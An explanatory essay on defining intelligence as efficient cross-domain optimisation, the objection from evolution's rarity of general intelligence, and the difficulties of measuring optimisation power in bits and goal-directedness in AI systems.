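# Intelligence as optimisation power, and the objection from evolution

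## What the definition is for and what the objection says

Some people who argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous use "intelligence" to mean the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes, with few resources and across many kinds of problem. They call this efficient cross-domain optimisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, introduced the phrase in a series of blog posts in autumn 2008.

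Critics object that evolution has been at work on Earth for nearly four billion years and seems to have produced general intelligence only once, very late. They argue that this would be strange if general intelligence were so powerful or so easy to produce. Their objection can mean that general intelligence is less useful than claimed or that it is hard to produce, and it is easy to confuse the two.

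### Why IQ will not do

An IQ test compares one person with other people. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky (2008) mocks the idea of using one on machines. He imagines the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane around a "Fly-Q" test based on the abilities of the average pigeon, with marks for wingspan and manoeuvrability. They would have learned nothing about lift. He has a similar complaint about the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. A machine indistinguishable from a bird can certainly fly, but knowing this does not help anyone design an aeroplane.

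IQ also covers too small a range. Economists can estimate what a few extra points are worth on the labour market, but their data only cover differences among humans. To illustrate a larger gap, Yudkowsky asks how much you would pay a chimpanzee to run your hedge fund. The arguments about AI risk concern gaps at least as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans, with humans on the lower side.

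The objection that a machine is only a machine, and so cannot "really" be intelligent, hardly matters to the question of risk. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, points out that if an AI carries out a series of actions that ends with everyone dead, refusing to call it "intelligent" doesn't save anyone. A system with only a weak ability to steer the future can't do much harm or much good, whatever anyone calls it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make the same point about consciousness, noting that chess programs already pursue goals without it.

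The people who make these arguments define intelligence by what a system can bring about and leave open how it does so. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* gives the practical reason that we usually want to know whether an AI will perform well enough to replace human workers or to improve its own abilities without help. This standard applies equally to an insect, a computer and Einstein. It leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, including understanding and inner experience, so anyone interested in those will need a different definition.

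### Optimisation processes

The basic notion is the optimisation process, which is anything that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering. A preference ordering ranks possible outcomes from worse to better. Nobody has to hold it consciously, and in one of the two standard examples nobody holds it at all.

The first example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. An ordinary player facing Deep Blue cannot predict its next move or what the board will look like at the end, but can predict with some confidence that Deep Blue will win. On a billiards table, by contrast, nobody can say where the balls will stop after a hard shot without working through the collisions one by one. In the chess game, the result is easier to predict than the moves that lead to it. *Optimization* treats this as the mark of an optimisation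 process, which is better predicted by thinking about its goals than by trying to trace its inner workings.

The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment under the post that any behaviour can be described as optimisation if one has enough freedom to invent preferences. A rock, for example, could be described as succeeding at lying where it is. Yudkowsky replied that attributing preferences to something is justified only if doing so lets us make predictions in advance, or at least makes some outcomes more surprising than others. The claim that Deep Blue is trying to win meets this test because it rules out most of the ways a game could end, whereas the claim that a rock wants to lie where it is adds nothing to the observation that it lies there.

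Natural selection is the other, less obvious example, since it involves no mind. Shaking a box of atoms will not produce a rabbit. Rabbits exist because organisms with helpful mutations leave more descendants, so those mutations accumulate over a few billion years. The ordering here is reproductive success. As with the rock, the description can fail. Sometimes gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, and a population can repeat this cycle indefinitely. Yudkowsky grants that this is not optimisation, because no consistent ranking fits it.

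He speaks of "processes" rather than "optimisers" partly because of natural selection and partly because of things like nuclear power stations, which no single engineer can produce. Building one takes many crews, an economy and a history of science.

According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, from 27 October 2008, such a process is more powerful the less likely its goals are to come about without it. *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, published a day later, defined intelligence by adding two requirements. The process must achieve its results with a reasonable amount of time and materials, which natural selection does badly because it works by running billions of years of live experiments. Its ability must also carry over from one kind of problem to another. Deep Blue does badly on this, since Kasparov would have beaten it at almost anything other than chess, according to the LessWrong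 Wiki's *Intelligence*. In 2008 human beings were the only clear example of both qualities together.

### The objection from evolution

If a general problem-solving ability were as powerful or as easy to produce as proponents of the risk arguments believe, evolution would have produced it early and in many lineages. Life has existed for about 3.8 billion years, but only one species has developed an intelligence able to found a civilisation, within roughly the last half million years. So the ability must be less useful than they believe, or much harder to produce.

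The biology behind this is older than the argument about AI. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr used it to argue against the search for extraterrestrial intelligence in an exchange with the astronomer Carl Sagan, which The Planetary Society printed as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996). Mayr wrote that adaptations favoured by selection tend to arise repeatedly. Eyes have originated independently scores of times, and so has bioluminescence, the ability to produce light, but high intelligence has originated only once. He could think of only two explanations. Selection may not favour high intelligence, contrary to what we would expect, as millions of species get along fine without it. Or high intelligence may be extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

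The objection has two readings. On the usefulness reading, general intelligence is rare because it brings little advantage. On the difficulty reading, it is rare because it is hard to produce, however great its advantage once it exists. We cannot tell from rarity alone which reading is right, because either cause could explain it.

Sceptics about AI often question both how useful intelligence is and how easily it can be built, and they could be right about one and wrong about the other. *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, an essay by Erik Hoel, repeats five objections from the technology writer Kevin Kelly. One objection, that intelligence is only one factor in progress, is about usefulness. Another, that cost will limit the copying of human thinking into other media, is about difficulty.

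Sagan replied to Mayr that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid. Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants refute this, since none of them ever became smart. But Sagan's claim applies only when other things are equal, and for living creatures they seldom are, as the theory of natural selection helps explain.

### How natural selection works

*The Selfish Machine*, a paper that compares biological evolution with the development of AI, describes natural selection as the only known natural mechanism that can produce functional complexity. That is why its record matters in this dispute. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others for any reason other than luck.

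The differences can be tiny. If carriers of a gene variant leave 1.01 offspring for every 1.00 that the rest leave, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by one per cent each generation, or about 21,000-fold over a thousand generations. A variant that began in one individual in ten thousand would then be in about two thirds of the population. (This leaves out chance, which matters a great deal while a variant is still rare.) Even for elephants, a thousand generations is a very short time compared with 3.8 billion years. Much of the objection's force comes from this arithmetic. If a small heritable gain in general problem-solving had led to even slightly more offspring in many kinds of animal, it had ample time to spread.

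But selection has no foresight. Sagan was far more hopeful than Mayr about finding other minds, but he agreed that evolution responds to short-term contingencies and does not plan for intelligent life a few billion years ahead. An organ might be a huge advantage once complete but take ten separate changes to build. Selection does not favour an animal with four of those changes just because six more would complete the organ. Each change has to benefit the animal that carries it immediately, or do so little harm that the change survives by luck.

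Human breeders don't have this restriction. *The Selfish Machine* notes that Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with them before turning to selection without a breeder. A breeder who can picture the dog she wants can keep an unpromising litter for the sake of its grandchildren, which nothing in nature does.

Selection also keeps a trait only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Brains need a great deal of energy, and Mayr thought this explained why only the warm-blooded animals, birds and mammals, show any real degree of intelligence. A sponge spends most of its life attached to one spot, filtering food from seawater. A brain would do almost nothing for it and would still use energy. The benefits and drawbacks both depend on how an animal lives, so selection may favour a larger brain in one animal and work against it in its neighbour.

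Both the benefits and the drawbacks of intelligence in that account are measured in surviving offspring, not in power over the world. An ape that understood the motion of the planets would have left no more descendants for it. So when the fossil record suggests that selection seldom favoured high intelligence, the evidence concerns how much intelligence helped grazers, hunters and filter-feeders to reproduce, given the demands it places on a living body. How much of that evidence applies to a machine with a power supply and an internet connection is a separate question, and the usefulness reading needs an answer to it.

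### What forecasts depend on

To forecast the effects of advanced AI, we have to estimate how large an advantage a more capable machine would have over people and their institutions, and how soon somebody can build one. The usefulness reading bears on the size of the advantage, and the difficulty reading bears on the date. If general intelligence is very useful but very hard to produce, we should expect the danger to come late but be just as great. We should expect capable machines soon if it is easy to produce but only modestly useful, and we need not worry much about them.

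*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a sceptical post from the same online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, questions how large the advantage is. It compares intelligence to a searchlight for discoveries that nobody has yet imagined. A brighter light speeds up discovery only if its reach grows faster than the distance to the next discovery, and the post finds no reason to assume that it does. It accepts that intelligence can do things evolution cannot, such as think ahead and reach a solution when every intermediate step would be a loss. But it doubts that these abilities give intelligence a large advantage, and points out that aircraft still do not match birds or insects for energy efficiency and manoeuvrability. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because which flyer is better depends on the job, and no bird can carry three hundred people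 across the Atlantic as an aircraft can.

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* raises a similar doubt with an example from politics. It argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. On this view, an American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and his own cleverness has little to do with it. This is a plausible description of differences between people, but it has the same problem as the salary data. No chimpanzee commands a government, however much its troop trusts it, and whatever explains that gap between chimpanzees and humans is closer to what the risk arguments are about.

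One of the searchlight post's examples about the date is now outdated. It was the question of why nobody had yet seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from the rules alone, which DeepMind's AlphaZero did in 2017. Chess is a single narrow game, and the result does not settle how hard general intelligence is to build, but it is a reason for caution about treating something engineers have not done yet as a permanent obstacle.

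Decisions already rest on both estimates. Some enthusiasts argue that the world should accept worse climate change in the short term to develop superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, which would then solve the climate problem along with others. *What good superintelligent AI* (2025) rejects this argument on the grounds that there is too little reason to believe we are close to a system capable of resolving major human problems, and so too little to justify taking substantial risks to build one. The plan would fail if superintelligence arrived too late, or if it arrived on time but didn't help much.

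## Measuring optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky expresses the power of an optimisation process as a number. The recipe in *Measuring Optimization Power* needs three things: a set of possible outcomes, a preference ordering that ranks them, and a baseline measure, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimiser were at work. Take the outcome that the process achieved. Add its baseline probability to those of all the other outcomes that rank equal to it or higher. The total is the chance of doing at least this well without an optimiser, and the optimisation power is the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal:

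$$\text{optimisation power of } x = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)}$$

Each extra bit of optimisation power halves the chance that luck would produce an outcome at least as good. An outcome that luck would match or beat half the time scores one bit, and one that luck would match or beat one time in a thousand scores about ten. One in a million comes to 19.9 bits, which *Optimization* rounds to 20. If all outcomes are equally likely, you can work out the score by counting those that are at least as good as the one reached. The second best of eight outcomes scores two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. The best scores three bits, and the worst scores zero.

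### A shelf of ten books

Suppose a librarian wants ten books in alphabetical order. Ten books can stand in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, and random shelving is equally likely to produce any of them. Only one order is alphabetical, so a sorted shelf scores the base-2 logarithm of 3,628,800, or about 21.8 bits.

We can rank the other orders by how many books are in the right place. If the librarian swaps two books by mistake, eight are still right. There are 45 such orders, plus the perfect one, so 46 orders are at least as good and the score drops to 16.3 bits. An order with only one book in the right place scores about two thirds of a bit, because 63 per cent of all orders do as well or better.

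Two separate shelves sorted correctly score 43.6 bits, twice as much as one, because the chance of getting both right by luck is the product of the two chances, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A machine that does the same job repeatedly therefore keeps adding to its score, as Deep Blue does with every game it wins. Yudkowsky accepts this, but notes that someone who sees that one program produced all the wins will be no more impressed by them than by the writing of the program.

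The maximum score on a single shelf is 21.8 bits, for putting the books in perfect order. A beginner's sorting routine, which compares neighbouring books and swaps any pair in the wrong order, always reaches this score. A genius would score the same, because the score for a perfectly ordered shelf depends only on the shelf.

Problems that differ enormously in difficulty can get the same score. A commenter under *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, compared subtraction with a hard problem in computer science: setting each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. If the formula has 300 variables and only one combination works, the chance of guessing it is one in 2 to the power of 300, so finding it scores 300 bits. A subtraction whose answer is a 300-digit binary number also scores 300 bits. A schoolchild can do the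 subtraction by hand, but no known method is guaranteed to solve every such formula in a reasonable time.

You can even raise the score by changing something irrelevant. Suppose you tell a machine to print the smallest number it can, and it prints zero. This scores 33 bits if the printer allows ten digits and 66 if it allows twenty. One critic, commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, complained that the metric mostly reflected the size of the problem and asked why anyone would call it "power".

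Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't trying to measure effort, because how hard a search is depends on who is searching. A sufficiently advanced mind might find chess as trivial as we find water running downhill. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it limits what the formula can be used for. We can compare two optimisers by their bits only if they face the same problem and it is hard enough that at least one falls short of a perfect result.

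### Compared with what?

The figure of 21.8 bits assumes that every order was equally likely without the librarian. If the publisher instead packed the books alphabetically half the time, and whoever opened the box shelved them in the order they were packed, a sorted shelf would have an even chance of appearing without the librarian. It would then score only one bit, even though the librarian did the same work.

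The baseline is supposed to describe the world "in the absence of optimization", but this could mean that the optimiser never existed, that it exists and does nothing, or that it acts at random. The score depends on which meaning is used. For example, leaving a car parked all day scores zero compared with doing nothing, but scores well compared with moving the pedals and steering wheel at random, because the car would soon hit something.

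An AI that affects the world only through a network cable has a clear random baseline, which is what would happen if every possible signal down the cable were equally likely. This approach also separates intelligence from physical strength, since the signals from the brain of a person who cannot move are compared only with other signals the same brain could send. But it doesn't help with natural selection, which has no such channel and no obvious list of actions.

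A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that reviewed the proposals up to then, imagined two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first button scores a huge number of bits if the baseline is every way the world could be, but only one bit if the baseline is a random press of one of the two. The commenter added that a good baseline has to reflect how hard a goal is in a given setting, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. But to build such a baseline we must already know what makes some goals harder than others, which is much of what we wanted to learn from the measure.

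Another commenter worried that the score depends on ignorance. The better we understand a machine, the less its results surprise us, so a machine we understood completely would seem to have no power. But the score measures how unlikely the result would be without an optimiser, and knowing every line of a chess program doesn't make random moves any more likely to beat Kasparov.

### Knowing what a process wants

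Hanson's problem with the rock also arises when we measure optimisation power in bits. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has about a one in a billion chance of occurring. If we say that some mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, we have to credit it with 30 bits of optimisation power.

Yudkowsky makes his answer to Hanson more precise with a rule about the length of descriptions. Suppose you have to send a friend the results of the thirty coin flips in as short a message as possible. Listing them takes 30 bits. You could instead say that a mind wanted a certain sequence and got it, but spelling out that sequence would also take 30 bits. Mentioning the mind doesn't shorten the message, so you should leave it out. If all thirty flips came up heads, "it wanted heads" is much shorter than the list, but "the coin always lands heads" is just as short and doesn't require a mind.

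So the description in terms of wants must also improve on the mechanical one. He thinks it does when we can interfere with a system and, though we can no longer predict its next steps, still predict where it will end up. Deep Blue, for instance, would still be the favourite if the game started from an unusual position that neither player had seen.

This rule handles the coin, but it is much less practical for a mind with complicated wishes, because nobody knows how to write those wishes down in full, let alone as briefly as possible. The length also depends on the language, since a wish that takes one word in English might take a page in another code.

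A high score isn't always evidence of an optimiser. Suppose we know that any optimiser present would have achieved at least 100 bits, and the result we see scores only 10. Luck produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries, but it must be the explanation here because an optimiser would have done better. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* used this case to argue that we should compare how likely the actual result is with an optimiser and without one. The number of bits gives neither probability, because it is based on the chance of any result at least as good as the actual one.

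### How much better?

The formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, so its result is the same whether the best outcome is slightly better than the second best or a thousand times better. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better, and that such an AI would be nothing to fear.

One reply was that this is a fact about the problem, not a fault of the measure. If every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99, then one bit gets you to 0.99 and a hundred more can add at most 0.01. That is true, but it means a large number of bits does not show that an optimiser will change much, which is what anyone worried about AI will want to know.

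Rankings also give strange results when outcomes are uncertain. Take three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that always brings about the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. An action with an equal chance of bringing about the worst or the best scores 0.79 bits on average, although its average value is only 2, compared with 3 for the safe action.

The natural repair is to use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Unfortunately these numbers have no natural zero or unit, rather like temperatures, which can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A sound measure has to give the same answer whichever scale we use. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes three attempts:

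- Alex Altair tried to define optimisation power by how fast expected utility grows, meaning the average utility weighted by probability. A rise from 1 to 2 is a doubling. If we add 100 to every utility, the same improvement goes from 101 to 102, which is growth of one per cent.
- John Wentworth showed how to translate utilities into lengths of code, measured in bits. But one extra bit then amounts to one extra unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the power.
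- The post's own attempt measures utility upwards from the worst outcome and asks what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This survives any change of scale. But the score depends on the worst outcome in the list, even if that outcome could never happen. With four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, reaching the best scores one bit. Add an impossible outcome worth minus 1,000 and it scores nearly two.

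The last attempt also does badly on the bookshelf. If only the perfect order has any utility, all of the expected utility comes from that order, so the share is 100 per cent and sorting the shelf scores zero bits.

Later in 2023 this search led to an impossibility result. It concerns measures that take three inputs: a baseline distribution over a finite set of outcomes, the distribution that an action produces, and a utility function. Six requirements seem reasonable:

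- A small change in any input changes the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number does not change the score.
- Adding the same number to all utilities does not change it either.
- An action that leaves expected utility at the baseline level scores zero.
- If one action has higher expected utility than another, it scores higher.
- An action that amounts to a weighted coin toss between two others scores the weighted average of their scores.

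A measure satisfies all six requirements if and only if it is the expected value, under the action's distribution, of the utility function after rescaling and shifting it so that the baseline's expected value is zero. The scale may depend continuously on the baseline and the preferences. Any such measure is therefore expected utility in other units. An informal seventh requirement was that the measure should be interesting and provide information that expected utility doesn't. The theorem makes this requirement hard to meet because only the scale is left to choose, though a clever choice might still reveal something.

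Yudkowsky's measure in bits satisfies the requirements about multiplying, adding and weighted averages, but fails the rest. For example, the action worth 2 scored higher than the one worth 3.

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the weighted average. His proposal measures how much an action disturbs the world using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The action's optimisation power is the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good. Someone who disrupts a whole library to move one book gets credit only for moving the book. An action that makes things worse has a negative score, whose size is the smallest disturbance that would get back to the starting point. This measure satisfies the other five requirements. However, in the direction in which the proposal applies the divergence, ruling out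 an outcome that the baseline allows counts as an infinite disturbance, so a librarian who is certain to sort the shelf perfectly would have infinite power.

### Time, trials and resources

The beginner's routine sorts the ten books in at most 45 comparisons. Exhaustive search tries one order after another until it finds the right one, which could take 3.6 million attempts. Both end with a sorted shelf, so both score 21.8 bits. A critic commenting on *Optimization* concluded that if we ignore time and resources, exhaustive search is usually the "best" algorithm, since it never misses the top outcome.

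The argument continued in 2012, under *How to measure optimisation power*. The post's author replied that the measure already accounts for resources indirectly, because it is based on the outcome achieved. If an AI is going to be smashed in a year and spends that year on an exhaustive search it doesn't finish, it achieves nothing and scores nothing. The critic answered that ten minutes of exhaustive search would then get a different score from ten years of it, so we would have to specify how long the search had.

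In the end, they came close to agreeing that the score makes sense for a particular system, including its code, hardware and available power, but not for an algorithm on its own. This settles the disagreement, but two systems can still score the same when one used a million times as much electricity. Yudkowsky proposed dividing the score by the resources used. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) includes resources from the start, defining value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce physical resource into progress towards its goal.

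### Where the optimiser ends

If the score belongs to a whole system, we need to know what the system includes. A commenter under *Optimization* said that he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but that on a desert island he could probably build a litter at best. His brain would be the same in both places. Another reader asked how optimisation power differed from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. One reply was that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when you buy a phone that clever engineers designed. If so, some of the bits belong to the engineers, and the formula gives no way to divide them up.

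The baseline has a more basic difficulty. To work out what would have happened without the optimiser, we must draw a boundary around it and imagine it gone. But the outcomes we are ranking are states of the whole world, including the optimiser. A world with a determined librarian and an unsorted shelf may be impossible, because she would have sorted it. We have to treat that world as equivalent to one with an unsorted shelf and no librarian, and decide which other differences between the two to ignore.

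A definition proposed in 2020 avoids the boundary by looking at the whole system together. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A sealed chamber containing builders, food, tools, materials and a plan for a house is an example, because if someone knocks down a wall of the house, the builders rebuild it. Rolling billiard balls are not an optimising system, because moving one changes where they come to rest.

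On this definition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is also optimising, but weakly, because a fence would stop it. A robot whose goal was to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence. The robot is the stronger optimiser because it can overcome more kinds of disturbance, and we can tell this without knowing how unlikely the final state was.

Critics soon found systems that qualify too easily. A metal bar that is hot at one end settles to an even temperature from almost any start. *Defining optimization* calls such cases boring optimisation, and observes that most people care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. But measuring surprise requires probabilities again. *Order-theoretic optimization* likewise argues that a ranking of states is enough to tell whether a system is moving up it, but that comparing how strongly two systems optimise usually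 also requires a probability measure or a utility function. It seems hard to measure optimisation without a baseline, even if we can define it without one.

### Can anyone compute it for a real AI?

Yudkowsky never expected an exact figure for most real problems. He compared his formula to ideal rules of reasoning that nobody can follow exactly but that show what practical methods are meant to approximate.

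We can compute optimisation power for a small, closed task. Suppose an AI correctly answers a hundred multiple-choice questions with four options each. If the baseline is random guessing, the AI scores 200 bits, as would a sheet of paper with the answers printed on it.

The most developed replacement, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares a system's decisions, rather than their outcomes, with chance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They start with a utility function and model how a system pursuing it would behave at each level of competence, assuming that its choices are otherwise as random as possible. They then measure how much better the best of these models predicts the system's actual choices than a model of random choice does.

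In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Its goal-directedness is 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese and 0 for a mouse that moves at random. Yudkowsky's formula gives the random mouse half a bit on average, because it gets the cheese half the time and is credited with one bit each time it does.

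Their measure doesn't change if we rescale the utilities, and it is always zero for a system that cannot affect the outcome it supposedly pursues. We can also use it to search a range of possible utility functions when we don't know the right one. But it still has a ceiling that depends on how many options the system has. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1, since its behaviour is just as predictable from its effect on the cheese. Someone also has to decide which parts of the system count as decisions. MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms only in small-scale experiments.

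Theoretical papers from 2026 mostly assume a level of power and examine what would follow from it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as anything that takes a baseline distribution, a goal and a number *k*, and returns a new distribution. At *k* = 0, the distribution stays the same. As *k* grows, the expected value of the goal never falls, and the probability concentrates on the best states. One version multiplies each state's probability by e^(*k* × the state's value), then scales the results to add up to one. If two states are equally likely at first and worth 0 and 1, the better one has a probability of 73 per cent at *k* = 1 and more than 99.99 per cent at *k* = 10.

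One version of the measure represents optimisation pressure with a parameter, *k*, that the theorist sets. Doubling all the values in that version has the same effect as doubling *k*, so the problem of units remains. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also has a parameter for optimisation pressure that the theorist sets. Choosing the parameter is convenient for proving theorems, but nobody measures *k* in a real machine.

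*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also uses bits, but to measure human power, which it defines by what people could achieve across all possible goals. On this measure, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. This is closer to the usual meaning of power because it includes things people could do but haven't done. It would be even harder to compute in the real world, where nobody can list all possible goals.

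*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures something more modest than optimisation power, namely how fully language models use their abilities towards a given goal. It estimates a model's abilities from subtasks and then tests whether the model fully applies them in a larger task. Most models did not, especially when they had to gather information. A model with very little optimisation power could still do well on this test if it made full use of the abilities it had.

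*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests how well a language model finds its way across a grid to a goal by comparing its moves with the best possible ones. One could turn its performance into a score in bits by calculating how often random moves would do as well. But the researchers chose the goal themselves, and they write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. For an AI acting in the outside world, we have no agreed baseline and no reliable ranking of the outcomes it prefers, so no version of the measure can yet give its optimisation power.

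## From optimisation power to intelligence: efficiency and breadth

The AI researcher Shane Legg collected 71 definitions of intelligence. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* identifies the one by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum as about the closest to Yudkowsky's. They defined intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. A score in bits accounts for the size of the search space, and "rapidly" adds efficiency. Their definition doesn't require breadth, so a very good chess program would satisfy it.

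### Building the definition

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) defines intelligence in three steps, beginning with optimisation power. Deep Blue has optimisation power at chess. Natural selection has it too, because the DNA it produces is far better at getting copied than a random string would be.

He then adds breadth as a criterion for intelligence. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither builds what the other does. A human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, like the bee, is limited to one field, while people can learn new ones.

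Finally, he adds efficiency, which separates human engineering from natural selection. Both work across many domains, but engineers are faster and need less computation. He suspects this is because people can reason about whole classes of designs without trying each one, but he leaves this hypothesis about humans out of the definition.

A system is therefore more intelligent the narrower the targets it hits, the less computation it uses, and the more domains its strategies work in. The definition doesn't specify how much breadth would make up for a loss of efficiency.

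Yudkowsky doesn't insist on the wording of his definition. He imagines early scientists asking why fire is hot. If they began by defining fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance once believed to escape from burning things, they would have built a wrong answer into the question. They would do better to point at the bright, hot stuff coming out of the sticks. He is happy to identify intelligence in the same way, by pointing at whatever comes out of brains and can play chess, price bonds and invent guns. He also warns that his definition may not suit the study of how fast AI could improve itself, because the narrowness of the target that a search hits doesn't correspond directly to most of what we can observe in history.

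### Wealth, power and resources

In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson asked how optimisation power differs from wealth or from power in the ordinary sense, since both also let people achieve unlikely goals. The efficiency requirement is meant to answer him. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits in a single domain, and the next day he took resources into account. A better general can win with fewer troops, but if two generals are equally good, the one with more troops will usually win. Optimisation power measures a general's impact, while intelligence measures how well he uses his troops.

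Another commenter offered a harder case, in which the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then bring about far more than Einstein can. The breadth requirement doesn't exclude him, because money buys results in almost every domain. He fails to qualify as a genius only because we count the money he spends as a resource. The password is harder to count as a resource, because using it consumes nothing and knowledge is normally part of what makes a person capable.

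Hanson thought that dividing by resources made little sense, and suggested using a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on several inputs. A harvest, for example, depends on land, labour and fertiliser, and an economist can ask how much a little more of each would add. Intelligence would then be one of many features of a system that affect its output, and the difficulty would be to identify which features to call intelligence.

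Yudkowsky answered that this works best when we can add up the inputs and outputs. Economists can usually do so with market prices, but the value of designs is harder to add up, because a second copy is worth little to someone who already has the first. Prices also depend on the judgement of traders, and if the traders judge badly, the prices will be unreliable. So we can't use prices to measure how intelligent a whole economy is.

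*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* concedes, however, that dividing by total resources is handwaving, and gives an example of how it goes wrong. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, but the second is probably much better designed.

Blind search tries possibilities at random and keeps the best. Each doubling of the number of tries adds roughly one bit, so it reaches about ten bits after a thousand tries and about twenty after a million. Going from 40 bits to 80 would take about a trillion times as many tries, so a mind that can do it with only twice the computation is using a much cleverer method.

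The ratio also makes a system look less intelligent the longer it works, even when its method hasn't changed. Blind search gains one bit per hundred tries over its first thousand tries, but only one per fifty thousand over its first million.

As a fallback, Yudkowsky compares systems that have the same resources. If one does better than another at every level of resources, it is more intelligent. If one does better with a second to think and the other with a year, neither ranks above the other. This gives only a partial ordering, which he admits he might have to accept. It gives a sensible result for the rich fool, since Einstein would presumably have done more with the same password.

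Measuring efficiency still requires us to decide what a resource is. Uranium, for example, is a resource only to someone who can build a reactor, so we can't list an agent's resources without already knowing something about its abilities.

### Tables, companies and language models

A machine could sort the ten books from the earlier example by looking up their current order in a table. The table would have an entry for each of the 3,628,800 possible orders, with instructions for rearranging the books alphabetically. This machine would score 21.8 bits, the same as the beginner's sorting routine, but it would do badly on efficiency and breadth. A table for twenty books would need about 2.4 quintillion entries, whereas the routine would work unchanged. Unlike the table, the routine can also sort names, dates or prices.

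But somebody had to fill in the table, and it isn't obvious whether we should count that work among the resources the table uses. Yudkowsky rejects the argument that evolution must be efficient because it produced humans. He thinks it confuses the maker with the product, like assuming that Deep Blue's programmers could have beaten Kasparov. If he is right, we shouldn't count billions of years of evolution among the resources used in human thought, and likewise we shouldn't count the work of filling in the table. A small ready-made table could then look very intelligent on a small task, and only its lack of breadth would count against it.

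The comments under *Measuring Optimization Power* discuss a similar case, a program that plays perfect draughts from the starting position. One comment suggested that if we judged optimisation by how much effort a problem takes, draughts would now seem to require none, because the solution is as automatic as water running downhill. A later comment clarified that the program still counts as an optimiser, and is the most powerful one possible for that game, though not necessarily the most efficient.

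Companies can also qualify, since Yudkowsky writes about "agencies" rather than agents in order to include well-coordinated groups. A company that designs engines, negotiates with ministers and runs a canteen has more breadth than any of its employees, but it also uses far more resources. To find out whether it is more intelligent than its best engineer, we would have to give her the same budget. She would presumably hire people, and we would end up comparing two companies. A company also has to be coordinated to qualify, because if its departments undo each other's work, it may not pursue any consistent ranking of outcomes.

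A language model, an AI system that learns to predict text, is much broader than Deep Blue. The same model can translate a contract, find a mistake in a program and explain a poem. But its goal usually comes from the user's instructions, and its effects depend on what we connect it to. One commenter pointed out that a vastly intelligent AI with no way of affecting the outside world wouldn't steer anything, so it wouldn't be intelligent under this definition. Similarly, a language model that can only chat would score lower than the same model with access to email and a bank account. It makes more sense to ask what the model would achieve with a given goal and a standard set of tools.

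When we measure a system's efficiency, we also have to decide whether to count its training. A language model can look very efficient if we count only the electricity it needs to produce an answer, but much less so if we include training, during which it processes far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

### Natural selection on the same scale

Natural selection easily meets the breadth requirement. It produced the beehive and the beaver's dam, as well as eyes, wings and venom. It can improve anything that genes influence and that affects how many descendants an organism has, whether the problem involves chemistry, mechanics or behaviour.

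Evolution does badly on efficiency because it has to build every design it tests, whereas an engineer can rule out a million bridges with one calculation. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* claims that human engineers would far surpass biology if they had 3.85 billion years and could run 10⁴⁴ experiments. Nobody can test this, but it is the right kind of comparison for a partial ordering because it gives both sides the same resources.

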